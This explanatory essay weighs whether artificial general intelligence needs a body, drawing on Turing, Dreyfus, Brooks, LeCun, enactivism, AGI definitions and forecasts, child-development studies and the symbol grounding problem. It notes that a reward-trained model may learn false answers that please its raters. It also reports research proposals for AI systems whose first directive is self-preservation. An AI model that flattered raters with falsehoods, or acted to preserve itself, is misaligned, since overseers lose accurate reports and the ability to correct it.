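# Embodied and disembodied AGI: whether general intelligence needs a body, and what follows for alignment

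## What do "embodied", "disembodied" and "general intelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that matches capable people across a wide range of tasks. Computer scientists, philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such a system could exist without a body. Some think intelligence comes from using a body to act on the physical world. Others think intelligence is a kind of information processing, which a computer in a data centre could do as well as a brain can. The answer affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It also affects whether such a system could be a moral agent (a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does) and how people could keep it safe.

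The question is about as old as the field. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) ended his paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by asking where the builders of a thinking machine should start. They could begin with a very abstract activity, such as chess, or give the machine the best sense organs available and then teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

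Turing had already argued that programming an adult mind directly would be too slow, because at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need some fifty years. He proposed instead to program something like a child's mind, with little mechanism and a great deal of blank space, and then to educate it. Rewards would make the behaviour that led up to them more likely, and punishments would make it less likely. But Turing noted that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than their total number, so the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels of communication, which could carry orders in some language, such as a symbolic one.

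Turing's child machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but he didn't see this as a great obstacle to educating it. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood and learned language through words her teacher spelled into her hand. Her case, he argued, showed that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller still had her other senses, along with hunger, balance, and the use of her hands. Her life is good evidence that a mind can develop without sight and hearing, but it leaves open whether one can develop without a body.

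### How current systems learn

Turing did not list the approach used to build the language models behind today's chatbots. These models started with language, as in his second option, but nobody taught them words by pointing at things.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. Given a passage of text, the model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, and it ranks possible continuations only by likelihood. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) puts this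 in terms of value: a purely predictive system does not order states into better and worse.

Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how the model behaves. For instance, developers show it examples of good answers, or ask people which of two answers they prefer and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes actions more likely when they earn more reward. Turing proposed something similar for his child machine. An action may be a written answer, a line of code or a movement of a robot's arm, and the reward may come from human judgments or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. One reason developers pretrain first may be that a reward carries little information, as Turing remarked. The text supplies most of the knowledge, and rewards then make the model more likely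 to do some of the things it can already do.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend and value. It can fail because the reward only approximates what people want, so a model may learn to give false answers that please its raters. Alignment is also hard to verify. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, even when able to predict some of its behaviour. Developers of language models are in the same position, since they can watch a model behave well in training without knowing which aims produced the behaviour.

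### Grades of embodiment

An embodied system senses and acts on its surroundings through a body with a definite location, as a robot does. A disembodied system takes in and produces data without a body of its own. It is still physical, since a language model on a server runs on chips that draw power and give off heat. Several grades of embodiment lie between a text-only system and a living animal.

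| Grade | What comes in | What goes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text | Text | A language model that answers written questions |
| Text with tools | Text, including the results of the system's own commands | Text that other software runs as commands | A model that writes code, runs it and reads the errors |
| Images and sound | Text, pictures, audio | Text, and sometimes pictures or speech | An assistant that solves a problem from a photograph of the page |
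| Simulated body | Readings from simulated sensors | Movements of the simulated body | A figure that finds its way through rooms in a 3D simulator |
| Robot | Camera images, joint angles, contact forces | Commands to motors | An arm that picks up a glass |
| Living body | Senses that face outward and inward, such as sight and hunger | Movement, and the upkeep of the body itself | An animal |

The biggest change near the top of the table comes with tools. A model that only answers questions receives no information about what its answers led to. Once it can run a command and read the result, its outputs affect its later inputs. Ma and Narayanan require this loop in their definition of an agent, which must sense and interact continuously in an environment, though that environment may consist entirely of data. Their example is a language model that lives on a server, keeps notes in files, writes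 its own tools and earns money online by selling small pieces of software, with a cooperative human to handle bank transfers and identity checks.

Writers disagree about whether having a simulated body counts as embodiment. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, include simulated agents in embodied AI because researchers use them to study how a body's senses and movements shape behaviour. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, though they also use "virtual embodiment" for control of a simulated body. Physical and simulated bodies differ in at least one way that matters for learning, which is that a programmer can repeatedly restart a simulation from a saved state but can't do the same after a real chemical spills or a real gear breaks. A robot therefore has to weigh whether it can recover from a mistake as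 well as whether it is likely to succeed.

An animal's survival also depends on its own behavior in a way that a robot's need not. An animal that stops finding food dies and loses its intelligence, while a technician can replace a robot's battery or arm regardless of what the robot's controller has done. Whether this difference is relevant to intelligence is one of the main points in dispute. Ma and Narayanan think it isn't. They see survival as a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment, and think a sufficiently hard goal in a rich digital environment could require just as much intelligence.

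The grades describe whole systems, so the same model can appear in several grades. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tested models on robot tasks and found that their success depended heavily on how the testers had connected them to the robot. The models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly. Some systems don't fit any grade well. *Physical AI* describes a traffic-management system that estimates conditions across a road network, changes the signal timings and checks how the traffic responds. This system acts on the physical world, but its sensors and lights are spread across a city, so it has no single body.

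### Three claims about needing a body

"Intelligence needs a body" can mean three things, and disputes about it often stay unresolved because the two sides mean different things by it. The constitutive claim is that a body is part of what intelligence is, much as water is part of what swimming is. The developmental claim is that a mind needs a body to acquire intelligence, but might not need one afterwards. The practical claim is only that some tasks need a body.

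A system could prove theorems, including some in knot theory (the branch of mathematics that classifies closed loops in space), and still be unable to tie a shoelace.

Someone who holds the constitutive claim has to deny that the system is intelligent, or grant it intelligence only in the thin sense in which a pocket calculator is good at sums. Briefly giving the system a robot arm would not change this verdict, and neither would having it prove more theorems, because the objection is not that it lacks a skill. This makes the claim hard to test by performance, and critics will ask what the word "intelligence" still explains if a system can lack it and still do everything people would expect of an intelligent system. A defender can answer that we do not define other natural processes by their outputs alone, since even a perfect weather simulation makes nothing wet.

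If the developmental claim is true, nobody should be able to build a system that proves new theorems without giving it a body at some stage, or else its abilities should turn out narrow and brittle. A bodiless system that proves new theorems therefore looks like a counterexample. One reply is that theorem-proving may be too narrow a skill to count as general intelligence, in which case the example leaves the claim untouched. Another is that the system may have learned from the writings of mathematicians who had bodies, and so acquired bodily experience second-hand. This second reply weakens the claim, because if writing can convey whatever bodies contribute, the system did not need a body of its own.

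On the practical claim, the prover's only shortcoming is that it has no hands. This is the least controversial of the three claims, but it is easy to underestimate. *Physical AI* describes a system that correctly explains how to pick up a glass but cannot estimate the glass's mass, find a stable grip, notice when the glass starts to slip or adjust its force in time. Attaching an arm to that system would not be enough, because controlling an arm is a separate skill that has to be learned. So a system that fails to tie a knot may lack the hardware, the know-how or both.

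The constitutive claim entails the developmental one, because a system that never has a body can never acquire something that includes a body. The developmental claim does not entail the constitutive one, and the practical claim entails neither. A video of a clumsy robot is therefore weak evidence about whether thought needs a body, and a brilliant chatbot is weak evidence about whether plumbing needs one.

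Whether intelligence needs a body is a separate question from whether a body is useful. Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding, the connection between a symbol and what the symbol is about, but not a body. Yet they concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied form, because it is so hard to build a simulated environment as rich as the physical one. They also allow that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That reply depends on their definition of intelligence, which consists of motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. Someone who thinks a feel for weight and balance belongs on that list will not be persuaded. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

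In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) ask instead what made the most distinctive human achievements possible, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. They name four essential ingredients besides language: invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They attribute the current limits of chatbots to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. The two papers appear to contradict each other, but both could be right if composing a symphony requires a body and intelligence as such does not. I would be wary of using human achievements to judge what is necessary, because everyone who has written a symphony unaided so far has been human and so has shared the common human traits, whether or not composing requires them.

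### What definitions of AGI ask for

Definitions of AGI settle part of the dispute in advance, because some of them include physical tasks and others rule them out.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs two questions that differ in just this way. The easier one, which now goes by the label "weakly general", first appeared as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* It asks for a single unified system that can do four things:

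- pass a Turing test, in which judges exchange messages with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can only resolve through everyday knowledge;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
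- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

None of these requires a physical body. The exam and the game require vision, and the game also involves steering a small figure through a simulated space, so the question requires a modest amount of virtual embodiment.

Metaculus opened the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, in August 2020. Its criteria include a robotic task in which the system, given suitable actuators and human-readable instructions, must assemble a detailed scale model of a car. The system therefore doesn't need its own body, but it must be able to control one it is given. As of July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. The model car is not the only possible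 reason for the four-year gap, since the harder question also sets a higher bar for conversation, knowledge and programming.

Most other prominent definitions leave bodies out. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) grades systems from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", which means outperforming all skilled humans. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, "Emerging" means matching unskilled humans in non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares a system with a well-educated individual and deliberately tests core cognitive capabilities rather than physical ones, as quoted on the forecasting page *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* The test also excludes economic value, so a high score would not predict which jobs a system could take over.

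Economic definitions of AGI differ in how they treat physical work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counts as AGI if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This excludes even the physical tasks within non-physical occupations, so an architect's drawings count but her climb up the scaffolding does not. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR quotes, describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". It does not mention bodies, and whether a system could meet it without one depends on how much of the economy's value comes from manual work. A 1997 definition, also in METR's account, requires systems to be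 usable in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. Many of those phases involve physical tasks such as lifting.

A definition of AGI that excludes physical tasks can still be hard to meet. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, put the date at 2050. That is well after the Metaculus median for a system that can build the model car. The comparison is rough because the two groups of forecasters are different people, but it suggests that the panel's standard of "every occupation, at the 90th percentile" is harder to meet than the Metaculus one, which includes a physical task.

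The harder Metaculus question requires AGI to be able to control a body, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition does not. No definition can settle the developmental claim, however. Whether a system could come to outperform the best lawyers, economists and programmers without having a body at any point in its training is an empirical question.

### A formal measure of intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to define intelligence for any possible agent, whatever its construction. Their idea was that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned it into a formula:

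**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E**

π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives its next action. Each μ is an environment, which receives the action and returns an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and is at most 1. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and that keep to this limit on reward. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, a measure of its complexity, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) shrinks as environments become more complex. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of the weighted rewards over all environments in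 E.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. The formula is still useful for seeing how the body fits into a very general definition of intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's formula contains no term for a body. A robot's observations are camera images and joint angles, and its actions are motor commands. For a chatbot, both are text. The framework treats all of these as symbols, so a body enters only as a channel for inputs and outputs. The robot's arm, with its weight and friction, is part of the environment, μ, so fitting a better arm changes the environment but not the agent. Anyone who accepts the formula therefore rejects the constitutive claim. The practical claim survives in a weak form, since an agent that can't handle rope or shoelaces loses reward in environments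 that require it, but those are only some of the infinitely many in the sum. The formula doesn't address the developmental claim, because it scores what an agent can do, regardless of how the agent became able to do it.

In the formula, the environment also cannot damage the agent's rule π, which keeps choosing actions even if the agent never receives any reward. The formula could represent hunger as a low reward, which fits Ma and Narayanan's view of survival as one hard goal among others, but it could not represent starvation killing the agent, as it would an animal.

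## Why might general intelligence need a body?

In Legg and Hutter's formula, a body is one of many channels for inputs and outputs. Critics think this leaves out something intelligence depends on. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it was bodily skill, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it was perception and action, and enactivist philosophers and biologists think it is the need to stay alive. Other writers argue only from the fact that every general intelligence people agree on so far has had a body.

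### Skills that nobody can write down

Most AI researchers of the 1960s wrote programs that followed explicit rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that human skill does not work like this. An experienced driver who enters a bend too fast doesn't calculate anything. She feels that the car is going too fast and eases off the pedal. Dreyfus's name for such practised, unreflective activity was skilled coping, and his argument about it goes roughly as follows:

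1. People understand everyday situations through skilled coping, which they acquire by using their bodies.
2. Nobody can state this know-how as a complete set of rules.
3. A computer has only the rules and facts that people state for it.
4. So a computer cannot understand everyday situations, and without that understanding it cannot be generally intelligent.

The second premise rests on a regress argument. A rule such as "keep moving on a motorway" has exceptions, and a rule listing those exceptions will have exceptions too. At some point the driver has to see what matters without consulting a rule.

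The third premise described most programs in 1972 fairly well, but it does not fit neural networks. Nobody writes their rules, and they can learn from examples to do things their makers could not put into words. Dreyfus accepted much of this in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, and offered a different argument. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network has to pick the one a person would pick. Dreyfus thought a network could do this from its own experience only if it shared human needs and had a humanlike body that could be injured in the same ways.

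If he was right, networks without bodies should generalise in ways that people find bizarre. They sometimes do, but language models follow everyday human meaning far better than we would expect from his argument. This is probably because they learned second-hand from people with bodies, who had already sorted the world by human concerns.

Ma and Narayanan treat the worry about unwritten know-how as a problem of limited bandwidth, and reply that a digital system can represent continuous signals. By the sampling theorem, a computer can reconstruct a signal exactly from samples taken at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. This addresses resolution, but Dreyfus was worried about skill, and a perfect recording of a cyclist does not enable anyone to cycle. Ma and Narayanan are more convincing when they add that pictures and sound can convey some of what text leaves out.

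Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, revived part of Dreyfus's case in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). He observes that two people can play Othello with pen and paper because the game consists of symbols, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. He concludes that symbol manipulation cannot solve many physical problems. Since he requires AGI to repair cars and untie knots, the practical claim follows, but the developmental claim does not. He thinks these problems call for something like a model of the physical world, which a system might acquire without a body. He proposes training one system that perceives and acts, instead of combining separately trained modules for text, images and movement. That could well be a better way to learn, but it may not be the only one.

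### Robots built in layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the way his colleagues built robots in the 1980s. Their robots first used sensor readings to build a model of the room, then searched the model for a plan, and only then moved. This was slow, and an error in the model could spoil everything after it. Brooks instead divided the work into layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour. His robot Allen had three:

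1. The lowest layer kept Allen from hitting things. A ring of sonar sensors measured the distance to nearby objects. Allen treated each object as if it were pushing the robot away, and moved in the direction of the combined push. It also stopped if something appeared directly ahead.
2. The middle layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so it chose a new heading at random, adjusted the heading for obstacles, and overrode the lowest layer's steering.
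3. The top layer made Allen explore. It picked a distant place to head for and corrected the course whenever avoiding an obstacle had pushed the robot off it.

Brooks got each layer working before he added the next. A higher layer could block or replace signals in the one below, but the lower layer kept running and didn't depend on the higher one. If the exploring layer failed, his robot Allen would still wander about without hitting chairs. Allen had no central model of the room, and Brooks thought it didn't need one because it could always sense the room again.

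Brooks extended his argument from robots to intelligence in general. Insects appeared some 450 million years ago, while writing is only about 5,000 years old. He inferred that evolution had spent most of its time on perceiving and moving because these are the hard part, and that reasoning must be fairly simple for a creature that can already do both. On this view, general intelligence is built up from perception and action, so engineers should start there rather than with reasoning. Brooks also objected to using chess to measure intelligence. In *The Embodied Intelligent Elephant in the Room*, Raghavachary quotes his complaint that it is unfair to dismiss an elephant's intelligence "just because it does not play chess".

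The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). Kirsh accepted that layers like Brooks's suit tasks in which the surroundings show the creature what to do next. But much of human thought concerns things that are not present, such as next month's journey or what would have happened if someone had taken another road, and Kirsh argued that this requires concepts and internal representations. Brooks's group built a robot that collected empty drink cans from offices, but nobody has extended the layers as far as language or mathematics. The argument from evolution also has a gap, because engineers may not have to build abilities in the order in which they appeared in animals.

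### Moravec's paradox

Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, attribute it to natural selection, which made people very good at what their ancestors needed to survive, so walking feels easy. Chess feels hard because people are bad at it, and even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever, loses to programs that are not especially difficult to write.

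People often cite the paradox in support of Brooks, but it also counts against him. He expected reasoning to be simple once perception and action were in place, but computers became good at several kinds of reasoning without either. The paradox is good evidence for the practical claim, but it is evidence against the developmental claim for abstract skills such as chess and algebra.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, uses the paradox to argue that AI needs a different kind of data. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can pass the bar exam but not clear a dinner table, which a ten-year-old can do without training. He calculates that a typical language model trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the child's two million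 optic nerve fibres each carry roughly one byte per second, which comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has therefore taken in slightly more data than the model, and nearly all of it concerns the physical world.

The calculation measures how much data vision provides, but not how much of that data is useful. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while each word of a text usually adds something, so a byte of vision is hard to compare with a byte of text. Children born blind receive no visual data and still grow up intelligent. The comparison is more convincing as an explanation of why language models struggle with physical tasks than as proof that they cannot reason.

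LeCun's argument does not call for a body either. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he described current systems as "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and complained that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions. His remedy is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. One example in his slides, V-JEPA 2, learned mostly by watching a million hours of unlabelled video, and researchers then used a version that takes actions into account to plan a robot's movements.

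Acting has a place in LeCun's wider programme. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes one system that learns from observation, a second that learns from its own behaviour, and control signals that switch between the two. Only the second needs something to act with. LeCun thinks the term "AGI" makes no sense, because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues criticise one popular definition of AGI partly because it specifies "cognitive tasks" and so seems to exclude walking.

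### Having something to lose

Enactivists see a problem that neither video nor a robot arm would solve. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell makes the membrane that holds it together, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that make it. Varela later developed this idea into an account of mind with the philosopher Evan Thompson and others. A favourite example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is food only because the bacterium needs it.

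Ezequiel Di Paolo added a refinement in 2005. Something that merely produces itself carries on until it breaks, and nothing in that process makes one condition better than another for it. To find some conditions better than others, it must also notice when it is drifting towards its limits and act to turn back. Di Paolo's term for this is adaptivity. With it in place, the argument is:

1. A being makes sense of a world only if things in that world are good or bad for it.
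2. Things are good or bad for a being only if it has to keep itself going and could fail.
3. General intelligence requires making sense of a world.
4. So only a self-maintaining being can be generally intelligent.

An ordinary robot fails this test as badly as a chatbot, because technicians charge and repair it. Some researchers therefore want to build machines with a stake in their own survival. In a statement for the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the computer scientist Alexander Ororbia favours "mortal" computing, in which the software cannot be separated from the hardware that runs it and the system's first directive is to preserve itself. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, think language models confabulate because they do not care about the truth. They propose agents that would prioritise their own survival and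 their ties with people, and would learn from this why truth matters.

Paolo and his co-authors define embodiment very broadly, to include anything that perceives its surroundings, acts on them and adapts to them, even a router that learns to manage network traffic. They regard social media recommendation systems as closer to embodiment than language models, because these systems learn from users' reactions and would not last if they stopped holding people's attention. A strict enactivist would object that a recommendation system does nothing to maintain itself and is kept running by the company.

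Ma and Narayanan's reply, that survival is just one hard goal among many, doesn't fully answer the argument, because an enactivist can say that a goal set by a programmer is still the programmer's, however hard it is. A better reply is to challenge the second premise. People care about mathematics, justice and dead relatives, none of which keeps them alive, and some have knowingly died for such things. Enactivists answer that these concerns grew out of a living being's more basic ones. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show that such concerns couldn't arise in another way.

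The third premise is also open to doubt. Suppose a system could do a lawyer's job, invent useful drugs and learn any new trade from a manual. Even if enactivists are right that nothing would matter to this system, it would be no worse at the work. As a constitutive claim, their argument is about what it takes to have a point of view and gives little reason to expect a limit on performance. It matters more for whether a system has interests of its own, as does the neurologist Antonio Damasio's related view that reasoning depends on feelings about the state of one's body.

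### The argument from known cases

Fellous and colleagues base much of their case on known examples of intelligence. They write that the only intelligent agents everyone recognises are embodied, and that there is an evolutionary continuity from the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to that of humans. From this they hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They suggest that a body may turn the "simulated" general intelligence that language models may already show into real general intelligence.

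The fact that all known intelligent beings have bodies does not show that general intelligence requires one. These beings also share cells and DNA, which few people think general intelligence requires, and we cannot tell from these cases alone which shared features matter. The cases are also not independent, because octopuses and humans inherited many of these features from the same distant ancestors.

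The fact that every intelligent being before the invention of computers had a body is almost no evidence that intelligence requires one, because we would expect it either way. Its probability is 1 if intelligence requires a body and very close to 1 if it does not, since evolution could produce a mind only by producing an organism. The record becomes informative only once people can build systems without bodies and see how far they get.

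In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) counts human intelligence as the only general intelligence available for study. To avoid mistaking human peculiarities for requirements, he tries to keep only the properties that any general intelligence would need. This is the right aim, but one example is not enough to identify those properties. Identifying them requires a separate argument, like those of Dreyfus, Brooks or the enactivists.

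The usual argument that general intelligence doesn't need a body is an analogy with aeroplanes. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), the neuroscientist Jianhua Cang notes that jets carry passengers between continents better than any bird could, without flying as birds do. Before people first flew in a balloon in 1783, every known flier had wings, but it would have been wrong to infer that flight requires them. Juan Gallego, another neuroscientist interviewed by the centre, is undecided. Part of him thinks that a machine would need a body to have human-like general intelligence, but he also suspects that goals and a sufficiently realistic digital world might be enough.

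Fellous and colleagues seem to agree with the second thought more than their hypothesis suggests, because they count simulated systems as embodied. Every agreed case of general intelligence has a physical body, so if those cases were good evidence, they would support a need for a physical body. The authors don't claim that need, which suggests they are relying on something else, probably the value of acting in a world and getting feedback from it.

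In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue that there is no widely accepted, objective test for AGI, so whether a system has reached it is a matter of judgement, and a system that had only language would not convince people. They may be right about how people would judge such a system. But if observers refuse to recognise a general intelligence until it has a body, every agreed case of general intelligence will have a body, whether or not intelligence requires one.

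### What the case against embodiment assumes

Ma and Narayanan try to show directly that a body is unnecessary. They take the four properties in their definition of intelligence and ask what each one requires:

- Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body, since a language model can predict text from statistical patterns alone.
- Motivation requires a ranking of some states above others. The ranking has to come from outside the symbols, for instance from people who rate a model's answers.
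- An understanding of causes requires interaction, because the agent has to find out what changes when it acts. A model that uses software tools can do this.
- Learning from experience requires a ranking of states and a method for reaching the better ones. Programs have learned chess and Go to a superhuman standard in this way.

They conclude that intelligence needs grounding and interaction, but not a body.

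Whether the definition assumes this conclusion depends on which claim the paper is arguing against. The four properties come from five earlier definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, none of which mentions a body or self-maintenance. The paper also describes intelligence as "mastery over one's environment" and allows that environment to consist of data. Someone who holds the constitutive claim will reject this, so against that claim the argument assumes what it sets out to show. Opponents do much the same when they include self-maintenance or car repair in their definitions.

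The argument has more force against the developmental claim, because one of the four properties might have proved impossible for a bodiless system to acquire. But it shows only that one bodiless system predicts well and another learns well, not that a single system can do all four things across a wide range of tasks. A Go program arguably has all four properties within its game, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Ma and Narayanan also say that none of the properties "explicitly" requires a body, so there could still be a requirement that is not obvious from the definition. A language model with tools and a memory is a better test than either of their examples, since it combines prediction with action and feedback.

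Their account of motivation also relies indirectly on bodies. The people who rate a model's answers have bodies, and their preferences reflect that. So the agent learns what counts as better or worse from embodied beings, though it does not need a body of its own.

Ma and Narayanan concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied form, which limits what their argument can tell a forecaster. In an appendix, they go further and allow that embodied experience may be the only tractable way to learn physical intuition. A route that is possible in principle but intractable is of little practical use. They expect embodied intelligence to come first because a rich world is hard to simulate, but their own money-earning agent needs no simulated world, because the internet already exists.

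Some of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "embodied" means. Paolo and colleagues would count a language model that kept learning from its user as an embodied agent "within a symbolic realm". Ma and Narayanan would call the same model a digital agent without a body. Both papers recommend building systems that act and learn from the results.

### People who grow up unable to move much

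The developmental claim is partly about children. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that infants lay the foundations of thought in their first two years by handling things and moving around. If this physical activity is necessary, children who are incapable of it should have lasting difficulty with thinking.

Spinal muscular atrophy provides a test of whether intelligence depends on movement, because this inherited disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles but largely spares the rest of the nervous system. Von Gontard and colleagues (2002) tested 96 children and adolescents with the disease, many of whom had never walked, and found their general intelligence to be in the normal range. The adolescents had higher verbal scores than their healthy peers. Rivière and Lécuyer (2002) found that toddlers with the disease searched for hidden objects as well as healthy toddlers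 did. In many of these children, however, the weakness appeared only after several months of fairly ordinary movement. Results are worse for the most severe form, which begins in the first months of life, but these children are hard to test, and breathing problems may have affected their brains.

Kopp and Shaperman (1973) described a young child born without arms or legs whose thinking developed roughly as usual. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) tested whether people understand others' actions by silently imitating them, using adults born with absent or severely shortened arms. Over eight experiments, these adults recognised, predicted and remembered hand and arm movements about as efficiently as other people, although they could never have made the movements themselves.

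Cerebral palsy is more common, but it is a weaker test of the claim. Roughly half of the people who have it also have an intellectual disability, but the brain injury that impairs their movement can also impair their thinking directly, so the lack of movement may not be the cause. Many of the others have normal intelligence despite severe difficulty moving.

Moving around seems to help some abilities develop. Joseph Campos and colleagues reviewed research on crawling in *Travel Broadens the Mind* (2000) and concluded that it speeds up the development of several abilities, including the search for hidden objects. In a small group of infants with spina bifida, who crawled late, this ability also developed late and improved after they started to crawl. Paolo and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten turned the carousel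 by walking, while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. Only the walking kitten developed normal visually guided behaviour, but the passengers caught up within days once they could walk around freely. Both kittens had bodies throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of controlling one's own movement. A simulated body or a software tool also offers a kind of control.

The human evidence therefore counts heavily against the view that a child must walk or handle objects to become intelligent, but it cannot show that a mind could develop with no body at all. Children with spinal muscular atrophy can see, hear, feel hunger and move their eyes, and other people bring them things they look at or ask for. They also have brains that evolved in animals that moved, so some of what children usually learn by moving may have been there at birth.

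## Can a system think and mean things without senses?

Unlike the children in these studies, a language model trained only on text has no senses, unless reading counts as one. It can write that apples are sweet without having seen or tasted one, and critics conclude that nothing connects its word "apple" to apples. On this view, the model means nothing by its sentences, however sensible they look to readers. Some critics add that it cannot think either.

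### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this predicament to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each character you look up is defined only by other characters, and so are those. An adult who already speaks English might make some progress, because codebreakers have deciphered ancient languages using a language they already knew and their experience of the world. Someone with neither would have nothing to start from, and Harnad thought that adding the whole of Chinese literature would not help.

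Harnad was writing about programs that handle symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. A programmer can read one of the symbols as "horse", but then the meaning comes from the programmer. The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols could have a meaning that doesn't come from the people who read them.

Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to senses. The system would learn which features of its sensor readings distinguish horses from everything else and attach the name "horse" to those features, then do the same for "stripes". It could then define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Only a basic stock of words would need a direct connection to the senses, and the rest would be grounded through definitions built from those words. Harnad expected neural networks to be good at finding the features.

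The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It cannot see the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at detecting statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

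This works for small talk. When A describes the day, the octopus replies as B used to. Later A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions and asks for an opinion. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is and could not build the catapult, but a vague compliment may satisfy A, who supplies the meaning. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus has never seen such a message and cannot work out how someone might use sticks against a bear, so it has nothing useful to say and the deception fails.

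Bender and Koller define "form" as the observable part of language, such as letters or sounds, and "meaning" as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the form. They use the story to argue that a system trained only to predict text therefore has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it gets. Their argument does not rule out that a machine trained in other ways could understand language.

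The story also does not show that a speaker needs a body. The octopus has a body and good eyes, but they don't help because it cannot see the coconuts. A camera on A's island would have been more useful to it than its body.

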